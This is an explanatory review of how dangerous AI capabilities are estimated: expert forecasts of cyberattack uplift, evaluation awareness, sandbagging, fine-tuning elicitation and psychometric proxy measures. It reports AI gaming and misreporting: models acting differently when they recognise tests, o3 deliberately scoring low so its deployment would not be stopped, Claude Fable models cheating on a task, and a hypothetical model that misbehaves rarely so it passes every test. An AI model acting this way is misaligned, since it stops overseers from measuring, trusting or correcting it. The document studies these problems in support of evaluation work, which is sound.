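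Cybench, the set of 40 hacking puzzles, records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The researchers chose five puzzles with times between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. For each puzzle, they asked experts to assume that the group had full access to an AI model and that this puzzle was the hardest the model could solve.

The experts followed a procedure called IDEA, which has four steps:

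1. *Investigate*: each expert reads about the puzzle and writes down a first estimate with reasons.
2. *Discuss*: the experts see one another's estimates and talk them over with a moderator. The aim is to share evidence and clear up ambiguities, not to agree.
3. *Estimate*: each expert gives a final estimate.
4. *Aggregate*: the researchers combine the final estimates mathematically.

The first three steps took 15 minutes per puzzle. Nine of the 20 invited experts took part, split into two groups. Two left halfway through, and the researchers discarded the answers of two others who had misunderstood the question. That left seven experts for the first two puzzles and five for the rest. The table shows the average of their final estimates.

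| Hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 min | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 2 h 3 min | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 h 4 min | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 5 h 30 min | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues drew a curve through the combined estimates and concluded that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. But the average for the hardest puzzle combines five final estimates that all fall outside that last range. The three experts left in group A gave 70% or 75%, and the two left in group B both gave 38%.

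Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B doubted the transport assumption. It thought that the puzzles were too unlike real malware development, which involves many connected problems at once, and that using a model effectively is itself a rare skill. More data on how models do at such puzzles wouldn't settle this disagreement. The researchers write that building more puzzles won't help, and they recommend tests closer to real attacks, such as uplift studies.

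The discussions may also have made each group look more certain than it was. On the fourth puzzle, one expert in group A moved from 40% to 55% after the other two had started at 55% and 60%. An expert in group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to focus less on how hard a puzzle was and more on whether it resembled a real network. The five estimates may therefore contain little more than two independent opinions. But discussion also had benefits. One expert first gave 75% for the easiest puzzle, where nobody else had gone above 35%, and then lowered the estimate to 30%.

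Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because they saw the puzzles in order of difficulty, and this pressure may explain part of the curve's slope.

### From one stage to expected harm

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to every factor in the formula. An analyst picks representative attacks, divides each into factors, and uses statistics and incident reports to estimate what those factors would be without AI. The analyst then picks a benchmark for each factor, asks experts how the factor would change as AI solves harder tasks on the benchmark, and combines the answers in a simulation.

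The new method fixes some faults of the pilot. Pilot participants had asked whether "solve" meant solving a puzzle once or consistently, so it now means succeeding more than nine times in ten. Experts now have weeks instead of minutes to make their estimates. For each factor, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them.

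This calculation shows how one uncertain factor affects the result. Only the malware probabilities come from the pilot, and the other numbers are illustrative. Ten groups each make 20 attempts per year and get into the network in 10% of them. When the malware works, they reach their goal 40% of the time. Each successful attack costs the victim $1 million.

| | Without AI | Group B's estimate | Group A's estimate |
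|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Chance of getting in | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the malware stage succeeds | 25% | 38% | 72% |
| Chance of reaching the goal | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Successful attacks per year | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| Expected harm per year | $2.0 million | $3.0 million | $5.8 million |

The two groups of experts therefore disagree about whether AI increases the harm by half or almost triples it. If the number of criminal groups could be anything from 1 to 40, the harm without AI would range from $0.2 million to $8 million, a much wider spread. But as long as AI doesn't change the number of groups, that number cancels out of the ratio between harm with AI and harm without it, so the ratio can be much more certain than a dollar estimate. The researchers also want regulators to be able to set limits such as $1 billion in expected annual damage,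 however, and that requires an estimate in dollars.

In a full model, every factor is uncertain. The simulation draws a random value for each factor from an expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Each draw uses values from only one expert, because an expert who expects a large effect on one factor often expects a large effect on others. Suppose one expert thinks AI triples both the number of attempts and the chance of success, and another thinks it changes neither. Averaging each factor first doubles both, which multiplies expected harm by 4. Keeping each expert's answers together multiplies harm by 9 for the first expert and by 1 for the second, an average of 5.

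Murray and colleagues give two reasons why their totals may be too low. Experts estimate average damage, but a few catastrophic attacks can account for much of the real total. The model also leaves out the possibility that a higher chance of success attracts more criminals.

### Results for nine kinds of attack

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine such models, covering attacks from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They divided the attacks into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. They measured AI capability with Cybench and with BountyBench, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards.

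Even the starting values required a lot of guesswork. In the model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, the most likely number of criminal groups is ten. The researchers began with 700 partners of ransomware services, an assumption based on the size of one well-known service. They assumed 200 of these were groups of about ten people, then kept the 40% that attack businesses of the right size, the 40% that both encrypt and steal data, and the 29% that break in through software vulnerabilities. Published figures for how often ransomware attacks involve data theft range from 30% to 96%, partly because they measure different things. Using 96% for the share that both encrypt and steal data would give 22 groups. The researchers' range of 1 to 40 groups reflects this uncertainty.

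The researchers asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make about 50 estimates for the ransomware model alone, so the researchers collected human estimates only for that model. For the other eight models, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

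Humans and Claude both estimated the ransomware model, and Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the estimates are multiplied together, three that are each 70% lower reduce the total by a factor of 37. The humans' estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times Claude's. The researchers had found in earlier tests that Claude's estimates tend to agree with those of the more cautious human experts. Using Claude for eight of the nine models therefore comes close to adopting group B's position in the dispute that the pilot left unresolved.

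With the AI of late 2025, estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for phishing by amateurs, because AI can research targets and write personalised emails. The estimates were significantly higher still with AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single factor explained the increases across all nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

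In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the harm. One reason was that Claude expected AI tools to get in skilled attackers' way. The other had to do with how it stated its uncertainty. The researchers calculate the average of a quantity as

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

An estimate of 1 to 40 attacks, with 10 as the most likely value, has a mean of 13.5. If the estimator then raises the most likely value to 12 but narrows the range to between 8 and 16, the mean falls to 12, so the model's estimate drops even though the estimator expects more attacks. Murray and colleagues found that Claude often narrowed the ranges in this way. They advise using their results only for comparisons and general direction, and not basing decisions on the exact numbers, but this problem can reverse the direction too. The espionage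 result is also hard to reconcile with a report the team cites, in which Anthropic described an espionage campaign orchestrated by AI in November 2025. That campaign is a reason to doubt that AI only hinders such attackers, though a single case can't refute an estimate of average harm.

Translating a benchmark score into a level of capability is also rough. OpenAI's o3, working in the company's Codex software, had found five of BountyBench's vulnerabilities. The risk model requires a single "hardest task", so the researchers ranked 47 tasks by difficulty, added up the ranks of the five o3 had solved, and used the total to treat o3 as able to solve the 14 easiest. It had solved only two of those 14, plus the tasks ranked 29th, 35th and 41st. The experts were therefore estimating the effect of an AI system whose skills were quite different from o3's.

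### Beyond the end of the curve

When the pilot's experts made their estimates, leading models could solve most Cybench puzzles that had taken human teams up to about half an hour, and very few harder ones. Four of the five points on the curve therefore described AI that the experts had never seen in use. Murray and colleagues present this as an advantage of expert estimates, since uplift studies can only test existing models, and nobody can run a realistic one for a state attacking a defence company. That is a fair reason to ask experts, but it doesn't make their answers more accurate. In the later study, experts disagreed more on harder tasks about quantities such as the number of attackers.

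Models then reached the end of the curve within about a year, if Claude Opus 4.6's reported perfect score on most of Cybench is right. The curve gives any stronger model the same 58%, however much more it could help a criminal. Cybench is no longer suitable under Murray and colleagues' rule against using saturated benchmarks. Switching to a harder benchmark means asking the experts again, which takes up to a month of part-time work for each risk model.

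### Checking the estimates against real attacks

The researchers tested whether expert reviewers would notice mistakes in the starting values, which are the estimates for attacks without AI. They falsified three of the 12 probabilities in one model, along with their stated reasons, and sent the model to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This suggests that a reviewer can catch large errors in the starting values. The test can't show whether the estimated effects of AI are right, and neither can agreement between human experts and Claude, since both may be wrong.

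Only outcomes can show whether a risk model is accurate, and Murray and colleagues argue that putting numbers on risk makes it possible to check. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the annual figures don't change, something in the model is probably wrong, whereas a prediction of "significant" damage is hard to refute. They plan to publish predictions before uplift studies, and expect those studies to be the least noisy test. They also think that security firms and large technology companies could see some effects in their own records. For example, one of their models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out many more attacks that both encrypt and steal data, enough for security analysts to notice.

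Records of real attacks are hard to use for estimating the probability of a cyberattack. Attackers rarely reveal their failures, and victims often conceal successful attacks, so nobody knows what share of attempts succeed at each stage. Ransomware figures also change a lot for reasons unrelated to AI. The average payment to partners of LockBit, once the most active ransomware service, was about $53,000 per attack between 2020 and 2023. It fell to $30,000 in 2024 and $5,000 in 2025, after police had disrupted the service. Meanwhile, the number of active ransomware groups rose by 40% in 2024.

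Even perfect records might not be enough if the scenario is narrow. In the illustrative calculation, group B's estimate implies an average of three successful attacks a year instead of two. If attacks happen independently, a year with an average of three still has about a 40% chance of two or fewer. Analysts would have to combine many scenarios or wait several years, by which time criminals would be using different AI models.

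All three SaferAI papers date from 2025, so they contain no comparison with attacks in 2026. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents under test reached real systems are a poor substitute. They give some evidence about what agents can do once an attack has begun, but none about how many criminals use AI, how often they attack or how much their victims lose.

A proper comparison also requires knowing which AI models criminals could use. The estimates assume that attackers have full access to a model's dangerous capabilities, so effective safeguards would make the real increase smaller. Murray and colleagues recommend tracking both the best openly available models and the best commercial ones, because attackers can use the two in different ways. Defenders may also use AI to improve their security, which the estimates leave out. If attacks don't increase as predicted, the experts may have overestimated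 how much AI helps attackers, or they may have been right and defenders kept up.

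## Whether a model behaves the same in a safe test as in real use

The estimates so far all assume that a model acts in real use as it did in the test. But a model may behave better or worse when it thinks it is being tested, and the results then misrepresent its propensities (what it tends to do). It may also be able to do more than the test showed, either because evaluators did too little to draw out its abilities or because it deliberately underperformed, which researchers call *sandbagging*. More realistic tests can help with misleading behaviour, but evaluators usually have to train the model further to find hidden ability.

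### The safe-to-dangerous shift

Evaluators have to limit the harm an untrusted model can do during a test, but a model in real use needs some power to affect the world to be useful. For example, a bookkeeping agent has to be able to move a company's real money on the job, but not during a test. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* calls this difference the safe-to-dangerous shift. A capable model with hidden aims could look for signs that its actions have real effects, and behave well until it found them. Evaluators can remove clumsy giveaways such as outdated dates, but they can't remove this difference without making the test dangerous.

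Developers face the same obstacle when they try to measure whether a model can tell a test from real use. They can't observe the model in real use until they release it, and they can't safely release it until they know that it isn't hiding its aims. Comparing its behaviour in a mock test and a mock deployment doesn't solve this, because the mock deployment also has to be safe, which makes it a second test. A model that recognised both as tests would behave well in both, and the developers would wrongly conclude that it can't tell tests from real use. They could also train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, but they would again need examples from real use to check it.

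This argument is about what a capable model could do, and doesn't show that any model does it. It also applies mainly before release, because afterwards developers can compare tests with real use. Some of the best current evidence comes from such comparisons.

### How often models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use, using 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

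Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That holds only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. An agent that can explore its surroundings might also learn more than a model that reads a finished transcript.

OpenAI has compared its tests with its users' conversations. Williams and colleagues studied GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November 2026 study that covered six models and used records from Codex, the company's programming tool.

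| Measure | In tests | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 classifies the run as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| GPT-5.2 mentions an alignment test in its reasoning | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Six models mention a test in their reasoning | 57.0–83.7% | 4.6–23.5% |

When asked, GPT-5.2 relied largely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. These figures therefore mostly show that current tests look artificial, which evaluators can improve, without showing that the models can tell a safe situation from a dangerous one. The last row shows that models quite often mistake real work for a test.

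Models can become more aware of being tested without anyone training them to. In March 2026, OpenAI published an analysis of a stage of o3's training that aimed only to improve its capabilities. During that stage, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model's reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes a small training run in which awareness rose even though researchers had first filtered out the examples that mentioned a test. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

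*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned being in a test.

### Awareness can distort results in either direction

In the six-model study, OpenAI's researchers tested whether models respected warnings and compared the results with similar cases from real programming work. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of the usual fear, that a model will behave well in tests and badly in real use.

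Much of this depended on what a model thought the test was for. The models succeeded in 46.1% of test attempts overall. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the aim was to respect warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought they had to resist malicious instructions planted in their material. In those attempts, they may have mistaken the warning for a malicious instruction. The researchers caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar pattern for the open model Qwen3-32B, which complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described a test of its boundaries.

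peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found an error in the feared direction. The experiment used a task that gives the model an easy chance to cheat, with and without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line hardly affected Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. For Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34% to 7%. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if it holds up, an evaluator who labelled the test honestly would have underestimated the cheating rate on that task almost fivefold, and the previous model's results would have given no hint of the problem.

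Evaluators can't correct for test awareness by adjusting every score by a fixed amount, because the error can be in either direction and can differ between models.

### Making tests harder to recognise

Evaluators can make tests gradually more realistic and watch whether the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic rewrote implausible scenarios in its automated alignment tests and added a classifier that checks for realism. Both changes reduced awareness of being tested across ten models. If a model recognises the crude versions of a test but not the realistic ones, that is some evidence that the realistic ones work. However, a model with hidden aims could pretend not to recognise them. OpenAI also warns that the next generation of models may recognise tests that the previous generation did not.

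Researchers have also tried to suppress a model's awareness of being tested directly. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes how changing a model's internal activations during a test made it act as if it were in real use. But the researchers had trained that model to behave differently in tests, so the technique may work less well on a model that developed this behavior without being deliberately trained to.

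Past deployments provide more realistic test material. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new replies in its own past conversations with users, its rates of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Agents are harder to test this way because their actions change files and network services, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another model simulate the result of each action, using the original code and records of similar actions. A judge model then compared pairs of real and simulated runs. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have the code and records, the judge made this mistake only 11.6% of the time.

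That is a good result, but the only judge was GPT-5.4, and a stronger model might detect more. Old conversations also can't show how a model will use capabilities that earlier models didn't have, and a sample of old conversations can easily miss very rare failures.

*Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* proposes using people to set an upper limit on how well a model can tell tests from real use. A team of trusted experts with AI tools would work in both test environments and environments connected to live systems, and try to tell which is which. Unlike an untrusted model, they can safely explore the live ones. They would also train a classifier on records of their work, because language models can pick up clues in text that people miss. If neither the team nor the classifier could tell the environments apart, a model of about the same ability probably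 couldn't either.

The proposal is expensive and doesn't cover models that are well beyond human experts. According to the paper, the main gap is in how a model might explore. A model could use subtle clues to decide where to look next, whereas the classifier is given only what people chose to look at.

A more basic objection, made in *Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness*, is that a dangerous model only needs to recognise real use occasionally and may not need to recognise tests at all. Suppose 1% of high-stakes situations contain details that nobody could plausibly fake. A model that behaves well by default and misbehaves only in those situations would pass every test. Evaluators also cannot find the most convincing of a billion real situations by running a few thousand tests. The same difficulty limits forecasts of rare harmful outputs.

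The essay then considers a case where tests and real use are completely indistinguishable. A model that misbehaved at random in one interaction in 10,000 would have a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without a failure. With 2 million interactions a day, it would misbehave about 200 times a day. No one has shown that a model can carry out such a plan, which would require it to follow the same policy in separate conversations without revealing it in any of them. The developer would also have a good chance of noticing 200 cases a day, but that would be too late if the first one did irreversible damage.

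### When a capability test bounds risk

If developers could show that a model is unable to cause a harm, they would not need to predict whether it would choose to. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* therefore defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper limit on how much harm a model could do in a particular deployment, such as how many security holes it could insert into a company's code each month. A test score alone gives only a lower limit on the model's ability. To turn it into an upper limit, evaluators need a separate argument that the test drew out at least as much ability as anyone or anything will draw out in use.

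Against human attackers, that argument depends on how the testers' effort and skill compare with the attackers'. A team of 100 full-time testers probably outmatches any lone terrorist who tries to improve the model with better prompts and tools. But the team can't match everyone who might work on a model over several years after its developer publishes the weights. A developer that keeps the weights secure can repeat the test as methods improve.

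It is harder to rule out that the model will perform better in real use than it did in tests. Outside testers have little way to check this. METR, for instance, had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that it hadn't suppressed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's abilities. Sandbagging is also hard to recognise because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) points out, the ability that the model is scoring below may not be known. A score far below the trend of earlier models would look suspicious, but the benchmark forecasts discussed earlier were off by up to 24 points without any sandbagging, so they would be unlikely to reveal a model that scored ten points below its ability.

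There is some evidence that models will deliberately underperform when they have a reason to. OpenAI gave o3 a set of questions and let it learn that a high score would stop its deployment. The model deliberately scored low in 1.7% of samples at the end of its capabilities training and in 10.8% after the rest of its training. In a second version, a low score would stop deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation increased during capabilities training only in the first version, so the model was responding to the incentive and not just to signs that it was being tested. The scenario made the incentive obvious, so these rates don't show how often models deliberately underperform in ordinary tests.

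### What further training can reveal

Evaluators can check for hidden ability by *fine-tuning*, which means training the model further on examples of the task and then testing it on new ones. If a model's success rate rises from 20% to 60% after a handful of examples, it probably had much of the skill already, since so few examples could hardly have taught it. Redwood Research sets out what has to be true for the higher figure to serve as a limit:

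- A model that would underperform on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks. This fails if it holds back only on one especially important task that the training set leaves out.
- The training penalises underperformance. This fails if people can't demonstrate or recognise the best work the model can do, for example because its best strategies are unlike human ones.
- The training then removes the underperformance. This may fail if there are too few examples, or if the model holds back so rarely that the training hardly penalises it.

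Another weakness of training by trial and error is that a model could avoid trying the approaches that would earn a reward. People can reduce this risk by telling the model which approaches to try.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested how well such checks work. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests, and another team tried to identify those two. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and probing activations, the second team classified only one of the five models correctly and flagged all three of the normal models as sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, still slightly worse than guessing.

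Yet training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the sandbagging models' full performance. The team still misjudged some models because training sometimes also improved those that were not sandbagging. This matters little to an evaluator who wants an upper limit, because the score after training is the one to use whether or not the model was sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues warn that a model they trained to underperform may be easier to restore to full performance than one that underperforms without being trained to. Their sandbagging models also all came from one base model, and the tests had clear right answers.

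A more serious limit for dangerous capabilities is that training restored performance only when the demonstration came from the task on which the model was holding back. Evaluators can provide a demonstration for a written question or a simulated network, but they can't safely provide one for an attack on a defended company or the production of a pathogen. For those, they have to train on proxy tasks and assume that any hidden skill would show up there too.

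## How to choose what to measure

Evaluators who cannot test the target have to choose something else to test. The table compares the seven main observables in the cases so far.

| Observable | Target it stands for | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| Success on software tasks of known human length | Long, independent projects inside an AI company | Real work is less tidy, and a program can't always mark it |
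| Success on hacking tasks under a token cap | An attack on a defended network | Nobody in the tests tries to stop the model |
| Principal components of benchmark scores | A particular skill in a model that nobody has tested for it | A model can be much stronger in one field than its general ability suggests |
| Milestone passes | Completing a whole self-proliferation task | An agent can take a route that the milestones leave out |
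| Output probabilities | The worst answer among billions of real queries | Attackers send kinds of query that the test lacks |
| Novices' completion of harmless laboratory work | Making a dangerous pathogen | An attacker may have more time and training, but no ready-made laboratory |
| Hardest benchmark task solved | The chance that a criminal group's malware works | Only expert judgement connects the two |

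Making the tests harder would strengthen few of these links. A hacking task that takes 100 hours still has no defenders, for example.

### Five criteria

The problems in these cases suggest what evaluators should look for in an observable:

- It varies across today's models. DeepMind's two Gemini models failed every unguided run on one task, so the results couldn't show which was closer to succeeding.
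- It has room at the top. AISI's six longest hacking tasks stopped being informative about Claude Mythos Preview once it passed them all on every attempt.
- It depends on the same skills as the target. Some cybersecurity experts doubted this of Cybench, whose puzzles they thought too unlike real malware development.
- It is stable across versions and test settings. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon became about 24 times as long when METR counted cheating as success.
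- It has predicted something harder that evaluators could check. Benchmark components fitted to weaker models predicted GPT-4's scores on agent tasks.

The first two criteria often conflict. Usually every model fails the tasks most like the target, while the tasks that tell today's models apart soon become too easy for newer ones. A test set therefore needs tasks of widely varying difficulty.

Output probabilities come closest to meeting all five criteria, because they measure the harmful behaviour itself, though over fewer queries. But forecasts based on them were too low for real users' toxic prompts.

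Psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, calls the last criterion *predictive validity*. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) also lists *content validity*, which means that a test covers the whole ability, not only the part that is easy to measure. Evaluators can check predictive validity when the harder task is expensive but safe. For example, *PACE* (2026) tests whether carefully selected, cheap single-answer questions can replace benchmarks that require a model to act as an agent.

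An observable that predicts a model's skill may still predict its behaviour poorly. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares about 20 models and reports that a general knowledge score correlated at 0.60 with success on agent tasks, but at −0.44 with a measure of misalignment and 0.08 with a measure of jailbreaks. The samples are small, but the results give no reason to substitute a capability score for a safety score.

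### Why guessed answers carry no information

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, propose a framework for comparing the dangerous capabilities of different models. One part tests knowledge with 3,773 four-choice questions in biology and chemistry, which they gave to 12 commercial models. A model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of such questions right, so they raise the bottom of the usual S-curve to 25%:

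P(correct) = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The amount that one question reveals about the model's ability θ is its *Fisher information*. The information from separate questions adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is one over the square root of the total. With this curve, a question that the model gets right with probability P contributes

(P − 0.25)² × (1 − P) / (0.75² × P)

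The table applies the formula to tests in which every question has the same P.

| Chance of a correct answer | Information per question | Questions needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 26% | 0.0005 | About 49,000 |
| 30% | 0.010 | About 2,400 |
| 68% | 0.155 | About 160 |
| 95% | 0.046 | About 550 |
| 99% | 0.010 | About 2,500 |

A model that is guessing gets the same score whether it is just short of the required knowledge or far from it. The last two rows show the effect of saturation.

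Guessing also makes it impossible to rate the hardest questions. Jin and colleagues calculate each question's difficulty from the share of models that got it right:

b = ln((1 − p) / (p − 0.25))

The formula is undefined when p is 25% or less, so they replace any such p with 25.1%, which gives a difficulty of 6.6. With 12 models, this applies to every question that three or fewer got right. If a fourth model gets the question right, the question's difficulty drops to 2.1. But if all 12 models guess, there is a 35% chance that at least four will be right.

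This hardly affects the ranking of the models. Jin and colleagues recalculated the difficulties, leaving out one model at a time, and the order stayed almost the same. It matters much more for extrapolation, because difficulty is least certain for the questions nearest to the dangerous task.

Only 304 of the questions concern specific hazards, while the rest cover the underlying science. On those 304 alone, the models scored 3.8 points lower on average but ranked in a similar order (rank correlation 0.93). General science questions are therefore a reasonable proxy for multiple-choice questions about hazards, at least for ranking models.

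### Separating the skills a task needs

When a model fails a complex task, the failure alone doesn't show which skill it lacked. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that has to find a reward hidden behind a wall in a simulated arena. The agent must understand that the reward still exists, remember where it went and find a way there. If it fails this task but does well on others that need memory and navigation, it probably doesn't understand that hidden objects still exist.

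Burden and colleagues turn this reasoning into a *measurement layout*, a statistical model that connects features of each task to several separate capabilities. For a simple version of the arena, the layout is roughly

P(success) ≈ S(navigation − distance) × S(vision − smallness of the reward)

where S is the S-curve. The two parts are multiplied because good navigation is useless to an agent that can't see the reward. The researchers then work backwards from an agent's successes and failures to the capabilities that would best explain them.

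Standard psychometric models estimate a task's difficulty from many test-takers' results. In a measurement layout, evaluators instead observe or rate the task's demands directly, as *Beyond the high score* (2025) explains. They can therefore describe the demands of a dangerous task without anyone running it. The prediction then depends on their ratings and on the rule for combining the skills.

That rule can greatly change the estimated chance of success. Suppose a model's technical skill exceeds what an attack requires by 4, but its ability to avoid detection falls short by 2. If strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another, the average margin of 1 determines the outcome, and the chance of success is 73%. If the weakest skill determines the outcome, the chance is 12%. If the two margins were equal in every safe test, both rules would make the same predictions, so the results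 couldn't show which one is right.

Skills are hard to separate in practice for a similar reason. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) had two AI models rate the demands of 19,535 benchmark questions from 0 to 5. Hard questions tended to require many capabilities at once, so the researchers merged 16 capabilities into eight. No question reached level 5 on any of the eight, and few reached level 4. Even a large set of existing questions can therefore have too few hard ones to measure the highest levels of capability.

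To test whether measurement layouts correctly identify an agent's capabilities, one group on Burden's team created 30 artificial agents with known strengths and weaknesses. A second group, which didn't know how the agents worked, tried to infer those strengths and weaknesses from the test results. The second group described about 75% of the agents correctly and was especially good at spotting a single weakness in an otherwise capable agent.

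The layout did not distinguish agents that had the skill from agents that imitated it, for example by going to the place where the reward was last visible. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) calls this *proxy substitution*: a system that exploits regularities in the test looks the same as one that has the skill. Estimates were also less accurate when the layout left out a feature that affected the agents' behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in estimating how well agents understood hidden objects was 0.28 across all agents, but 0.13 for those whose behaviour depended only on features in the layout.

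### Stating a theory of capability

Choosing a rule for combining skills means choosing what counts as being capable. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every evaluation relies on such a theory and that evaluators should state it. They compare several theories from psychometrics:

- Classical test theory takes capability to be the average score, so every question counts equally.
- Item response theory, the source of the S-curve, takes it to be a hidden ability, so success on harder questions counts for more.
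- Cognitive diagnostic models take it to be a list of skills that a model has or lacks. A task may require all of the skills or any one of them.
- Bayesian network skill models add links between the skills, so that mastery of one can depend on another.

DeepMind's milestone method implicitly uses an "all of them" theory, which is why its estimates were too low when agents found another route.

Jo and Wilson applied the four theories to the same answers from seven small open models on eight language tasks. One model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a higher estimated ability on the one with harder questions. Estimates of social reasoning also rose markedly when the researchers added world knowledge to the list of skills, because missing knowledge could now explain some of the wrong answers.

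These theories were developed for testing people, and they treat mistakes as random. AI models also make systematic mistakes that depend on how someone words a question or sets up the test. Adding more questions in the same style will not average these mistakes out. Jo and Wilson therefore recommend that evaluators report which sources of variation they averaged over and which they held fixed, and repeat the analysis under another plausible theory.

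They consider the objection that a benchmark should be judged by how well it predicts real outcomes, whether or not its scores have a clear meaning. They agree that outcomes matter most, but reply that a stated theory makes clear what the benchmark is predicting. A stronger reply for dangerous capabilities is that evaluators have no outcomes from the target regime to compare scores with, so the theory has to justify the extrapolation.

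### A proposed test for proxies

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to decide whether a safe task is an acceptable proxy. Evaluators would describe every task with 18 numbers covering its mental demands, fields of knowledge, resources and risks, and use these to calculate how similar two tasks are. A proxy would have to predict results on similar tasks before evaluators could extend the findings to less similar ones.

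They suggest requiring an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, meaning that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in results not used for fitting. That is a low threshold, because at 0.25 the typical prediction error is only 13% smaller than if evaluators ignored the proxy and always predicted the average. The appendix sets an even lower threshold, a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.06 and reduces the typical error by 3%.

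The appendix also gives a formula for the chance that a proxy with similarity S to its target will meet the standard:

P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₀ + β₁S)))

In Vaccaro and colleagues' worked example, the proxy is designing a way to make a harmless protein, and the target is planning how to acquire biological materials that could be misused. The similarity between the two is 0.78, which gives an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. But they assumed the values of β₀ and β₁ for illustration. With those values, even a task with zero similarity to the target would have a 68% chance of being a valid proxy.

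Estimating the real correlations between uplift on proxy tasks and uplift on target tasks would take many human trials. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.25 from zero takes about 62 pairs of tasks, and each pair requires measuring uplift on both the proxy and the target. One review lists only nine public evaluations of how much AI helps people with harmful tasks.

Evaluators can measure uplift on both the proxy and the target only if both tasks are safe. They could fit the formula to pairs of safe tasks and apply it to a dangerous target, but they would be assuming that similarity between tasks relates to uplift in the same way there. The proposal is still useful because it would identify proxies that fail to predict even safe tasks and require evaluators to state how far they are extrapolating.

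### From nearby tasks to distant ones

The best evidence on how predictions weaken with distance comes from ordinary benchmarks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to rate the demands of 16,108 questions on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science. It then used the ratings to predict which questions each of 15 language models would get right.

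They compared this with two methods that used only the text of the question. One fine-tuned a language model to make the prediction, and the other used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a question the tested model got right above one it got wrong, so guessing gives 0.5. The scores are averages weighted toward stronger models.

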